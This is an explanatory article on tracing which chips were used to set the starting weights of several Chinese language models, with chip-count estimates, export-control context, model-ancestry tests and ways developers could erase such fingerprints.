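| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3, July 2026, and Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 (both GB200 or GB300) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3, June 2026 (B200 or B300) |
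| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 (GB200 or GB300) |

K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more training at the end, so the six models probably come from five separate starts. DeepSeek's two V4 models match different groups of chips, which suggests the company had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell machine.

### Could an AMD chip have done it?

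AMD's MI300X, a rival to Nvidia's chips, can produce the same layouts. When DePue ran one with only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units active, its layouts matched those of the Blackwell chips.

He could rule this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips sometimes round a result differently. The two makers' chips produced different results for 377 of the surviving values. Kasanmascheff reports that 363 of these matched Nvidia's result, none matched AMD's, and 14 matched neither.

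The rounding test did not settle the question for the other five models. DePue thinks AMD chips are very unlikely for these, because a developer would have had to switch off the same number of units on every chip that set the starting values. That seems right for 148 units. The argument is slightly weaker for 152, because Tom's Hardware mentions that an AMD chip with 304 units could be set up as two groups of 152. But developers have little reason to divide their chips like this when starting a very large model. Even if DePue is wrong about the maker, these companies would still have had access to restricted hardware, because AMD's chips also need a licence for export to China.

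### Who has repeated the work

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results independently, but he does not name them. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, so an anonymous endorsement from them is weak evidence.

The code would be better evidence because others can run it. According to Soha, which cites an analysis by New Runtime, the public version in mid-November had data for five sets of weights but not for V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers reviewers the scripts and test outputs on request.

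A full replication would cost little compared with retraining a model. It would require downloading the weights, renting a B300 briefly and running ordinary PyTorch with the seed that DePue found. His claims about V4-Flash deserve a good deal of confidence even before anyone replicates them, because an invented result would be easy to expose.

### From starting values to training

Filling a model's tables with random starting values takes very little time, while training takes months, so a developer could do the two on different kinds of chip. Engineers normally run both steps from the same program on the same machines, however, which makes the starting values good evidence of which chips were used for training. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer which trained on Blackwell would also have set the starting values there with probability 0.9, and one which trained on other chips would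 have done so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, so finding that V4-Flash's starting values were set on Blackwell would raise a reader's belief that it was trained there from 50% to 90%.

Unemployment Labs writes that the fingerprint supports the inference "without proving" it. Fernholz is less careful in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, which first reports that the models were trained on restricted chips and only later adds that they may not have been trained entirely on them.

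Starting values can also be older than the model that contains them. Most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, presumably because Moonshot added a new component to an old model. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.ai), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper, and he concludes that not every Chinese laboratory has switched to Blackwell. But any of these companies could have continued training an older model on newer chips, which would leave the Hopper fingerprint in place.

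### How many chips

The weights contain no record of the number of chips, so DePue estimated it from the usual 6 operations per active parameter per token. He assumed that Blackwell chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed and that most runs took two to three months. These are the figures in the revised report:

| Model | Lowest and highest plausible number of chips | Most likely number |
|---|---|---|
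| Kimi K3 | 1,000 to 8,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 to 6,000 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 to 6,500 | 1,100 to 1,650 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 to 4,500 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 to 2,000 | 500 to 600 |

The press article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* puts K3 at 4,500 chips, V4-Pro at 3,000 and all five runs at about 12,000, but the best estimates in the revised report add up to 6,600 to 9,250. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) says the report was revised on 12 November, so the higher figures probably come from an earlier version. The Vanguard article also says that DePue's group is not confident in the estimates.

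As a check, the group applied the same calculation to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This match gives only limited support to the V4 estimate, because the calculation's assumption that chips run at 35% of their maximum speed was bound to work well for V3. V3's chips averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is 34% of a Hopper chip's maximum with 16-bit numbers. If DeepSeek's engineers got only half that share out of the newer chips, V4 would have needed twice as many for the same period.

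The cost estimates depend on the same assumptions and on a price of about $70,000 per chip, which DePue derived from press reports about a large purchase for ByteDance. At that price, the five groups of chips would have cost about $460 million to $650 million.

### Where the chips were

A model's starting values don't depend on where the chip was or who owned it. A Chinese company could have used Blackwell chips in China, for instance smuggled ones, or rented time on them in another country. Both routes seem to be large. Fernholz cites Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, and that Malaysia imported 275,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in the same two years.

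The American Commerce Department's guidance of May 2026 applies the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, even if the chips go to another country. But Tom's Hardware wrote that, as far as it could tell, Chinese companies may legally rent Blackwell hardware abroad. A Blackwell fingerprint could therefore result from either a crime or an ordinary cloud contract. Unemployment Labs does not claim that anyone violated export controls.

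### Earlier claims about the chips

Before DePue's report, the public had to rely on other people's claims about which chips DeepSeek and Moonshot used. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing a model with several thousand Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centres in countries that allowed their sale, and after the server makers' inspections, people took the machines apart and shipped them to China.

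Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* notes that The Information relied on six unnamed sources. Nvidia's reply is hardly neutral either, since it has a strong interest in denying that its chips reach China illegally.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which the government believed were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the official also expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of American chips before releasing the model, which was supposed to come out a week later.

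When V4 came out in April, its unused rows still matched a B300. DeepSeek either never tried to remove the traces or missed these. The official's main claim has held up better than the predictions, since V4-Flash did start on a Blackwell chip. The fingerprint is not evidence for the claim about Inner Mongolia or for The Information's account of the smuggling.

The accusation against Moonshot was more specific. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* likewise describes both purchases and rented time on foreign clouds. Four months later, DePue found that K3's starting values matched the GB200 or GB300, not the B200 or B300. Kratsios could easily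 have been wrong, so the agreement makes his account more credible, at least about the type of chip. Because DePue's evidence comes from the weights rather than intelligence reports, it corroborates the claim much better than another official repeating it would.

Some journalists reported instead that DeepSeek had trained V4 only on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek never names them as training hardware in its technical reports. Of the notable laboratories that Ríos and colleagues examined, only Zhipu had documented training on Ascend chips.

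The story may have come from DeepSeek's work to make V4 run on Huawei's chips after training. In *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab*, aiproem says this took real research effort, "even if it's only just inference first", and repeats a rumour that it delayed V4 by almost three months. Running a finished model is much easier than training one because it does not require calculating corrections to the weights or keeping thousands of machines synchronised for weeks.

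Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole industry. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. There are exceptions, such as GLM-Image, which Zhipu says it trained entirely on domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, makes a similar claim about LongCat-2.0, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in that model's weights. The match with Nvidia's rounding shows that V4-Flash's training did not start on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek could still have used some of them later in training.

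### Tracing a model's ancestry

Outsiders can also use weights to find out whether a developer built its model on another company's. The simplest test is to compare the weights of two models of the same design, position by position. The correlation will be close to 1 if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, and close to 0 if the two started from different random numbers. A million weights are enough to tell these cases apart, since unrelated models would show chance correlations of only about 0.001.

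A shared seed is weaker evidence than it seems that one model was built from another. V3 and V4-Flash have the same seed, but the chips arranged the resulting random numbers differently, so V4-Flash cannot be a continuation of V3. DeepSeek probably left the seed unchanged in its code. Two unrelated companies might also choose the same seed, because programmers often pick from the same few numbers, such as 42.

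*SeedPrints* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether models grew from the same random starting weights. Even before training, these weights alone make a model prefer some tokens to others when given random input. In experiments with models designed like Llama and Qwen, the researchers found that traces of these preferences last through training, which the test detects. The test can help where fine-tuning has changed the weights too much for a simple comparison, but it requires access to both the model and its suspected ancestor.

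A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how such tests can go wrong. Huawei released the model in mid-2025 and presented it as a product of its own Ascend chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had calculated the standard deviation of each layer's attention weights and compared how it changed from the first layer to the last in each model. The correlation between the two models was 0.927.

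The formula for DePue's search assumes independent numbers, but neighbouring layers of a model are not independent. It is therefore unreliable when it puts a correlation of 0.927 across Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers more than six standard deviations from chance. If attention weights tend to become more varied in the deeper layers of most models, any two such models will show a high correlation. Huawei's defenders replied that the method gave correlations well above 0.8 for models that nobody believed to be related. HonestAGI had also compared only a few dozen summary numbers rather than the billions of weights behind them.

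Huawei's research laboratory denied building Pangu on another company's model and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Someone claiming to work on Pangu then published an anonymous letter accusing the team of copying, but outsiders could not verify who wrote it. The correlation is poor evidence against Huawei, but it does not clear the company either. Whether Pangu was built on a Qwen model matters to the argument about chips, because training an existing model further on Ascend hardware would be a much smaller achievement than training a large model from scratch.

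When a model is closed, outsiders cannot make any of these comparisons and must rely on accidental disclosures. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a tool for programmers, launched its model Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. A user noticed an internal model name containing "kimi" in data returned by the service. Cursor then confirmed the origin, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said the use was authorised. A Cursor executive said only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

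A model built on another company's weights is hard to assign to one country or company. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) sorts models by their base weights, with a separate list for Nvidia's Nemotron family. Nvidia has trained some Nemotron models from scratch and built others on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, so two models with the same American brand can have different origins. A company that bans Chinese models because of doubts about their training data would need to check a model's base as well as its name. But later training can considerably change the safeguards and political answers that a model gets from its base.

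### Removing the traces

A developer that knows about these tests can easily defeat most of them. It can remove the clearest hardware traces by overwriting the rows for unused tokens with zeros or new random numbers. This will not change the model's ordinary answers, because nobody's text contains those tokens. It can also generate the starting values on an ordinary processor, where the layout does not depend on the graphics chip. Or it can generate them on an H800 and train on Blackwell, which would lead outsiders to wrongly identify the training hardware as Hopper.

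The faint traces in the other weights take more work to remove, but a developer can hide them from a simple comparison by changing the order of the neurons. Many parts of a language model calculate something like

y = B f(Ax)

where A and B are tables of weights and f is a simple function applied to each neuron separately. If the developer shuffles the rows of A and shuffles the columns of B in the same way, y stays exactly the same, but almost every weight is now in a different place. Each expert in V3 has 2,048 neurons, so there are 2,048! possible orders. This would also disguise a copied model from anyone who compares weights position by position. A determined tester could still look for pairs of similar neurons and put them back in order, which is feasible if later training has not changed them much.

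Now that DePue has published his method, the absence of a Blackwell fingerprint will become less informative. Suppose that 80% of models started on Blackwell used to show the pattern, but only 30% will once developers know about it. For a reader who initially saw a 50% chance that a model was started on Blackwell, a missing pattern would previously have lowered that estimate to 17%, but in future would lower it only to 41%. A Blackwell pattern will still be strong evidence if it appears, since a Chinese developer has no obvious reason to fake one.

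DePue could not recover a fingerprint from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which came out before his report. DeepSeek may have removed the traces, as the American official had expected it to do with V4. It may equally have changed how it sets the starting values for an ordinary technical reason, or trained the model in a way that overwrote those values.
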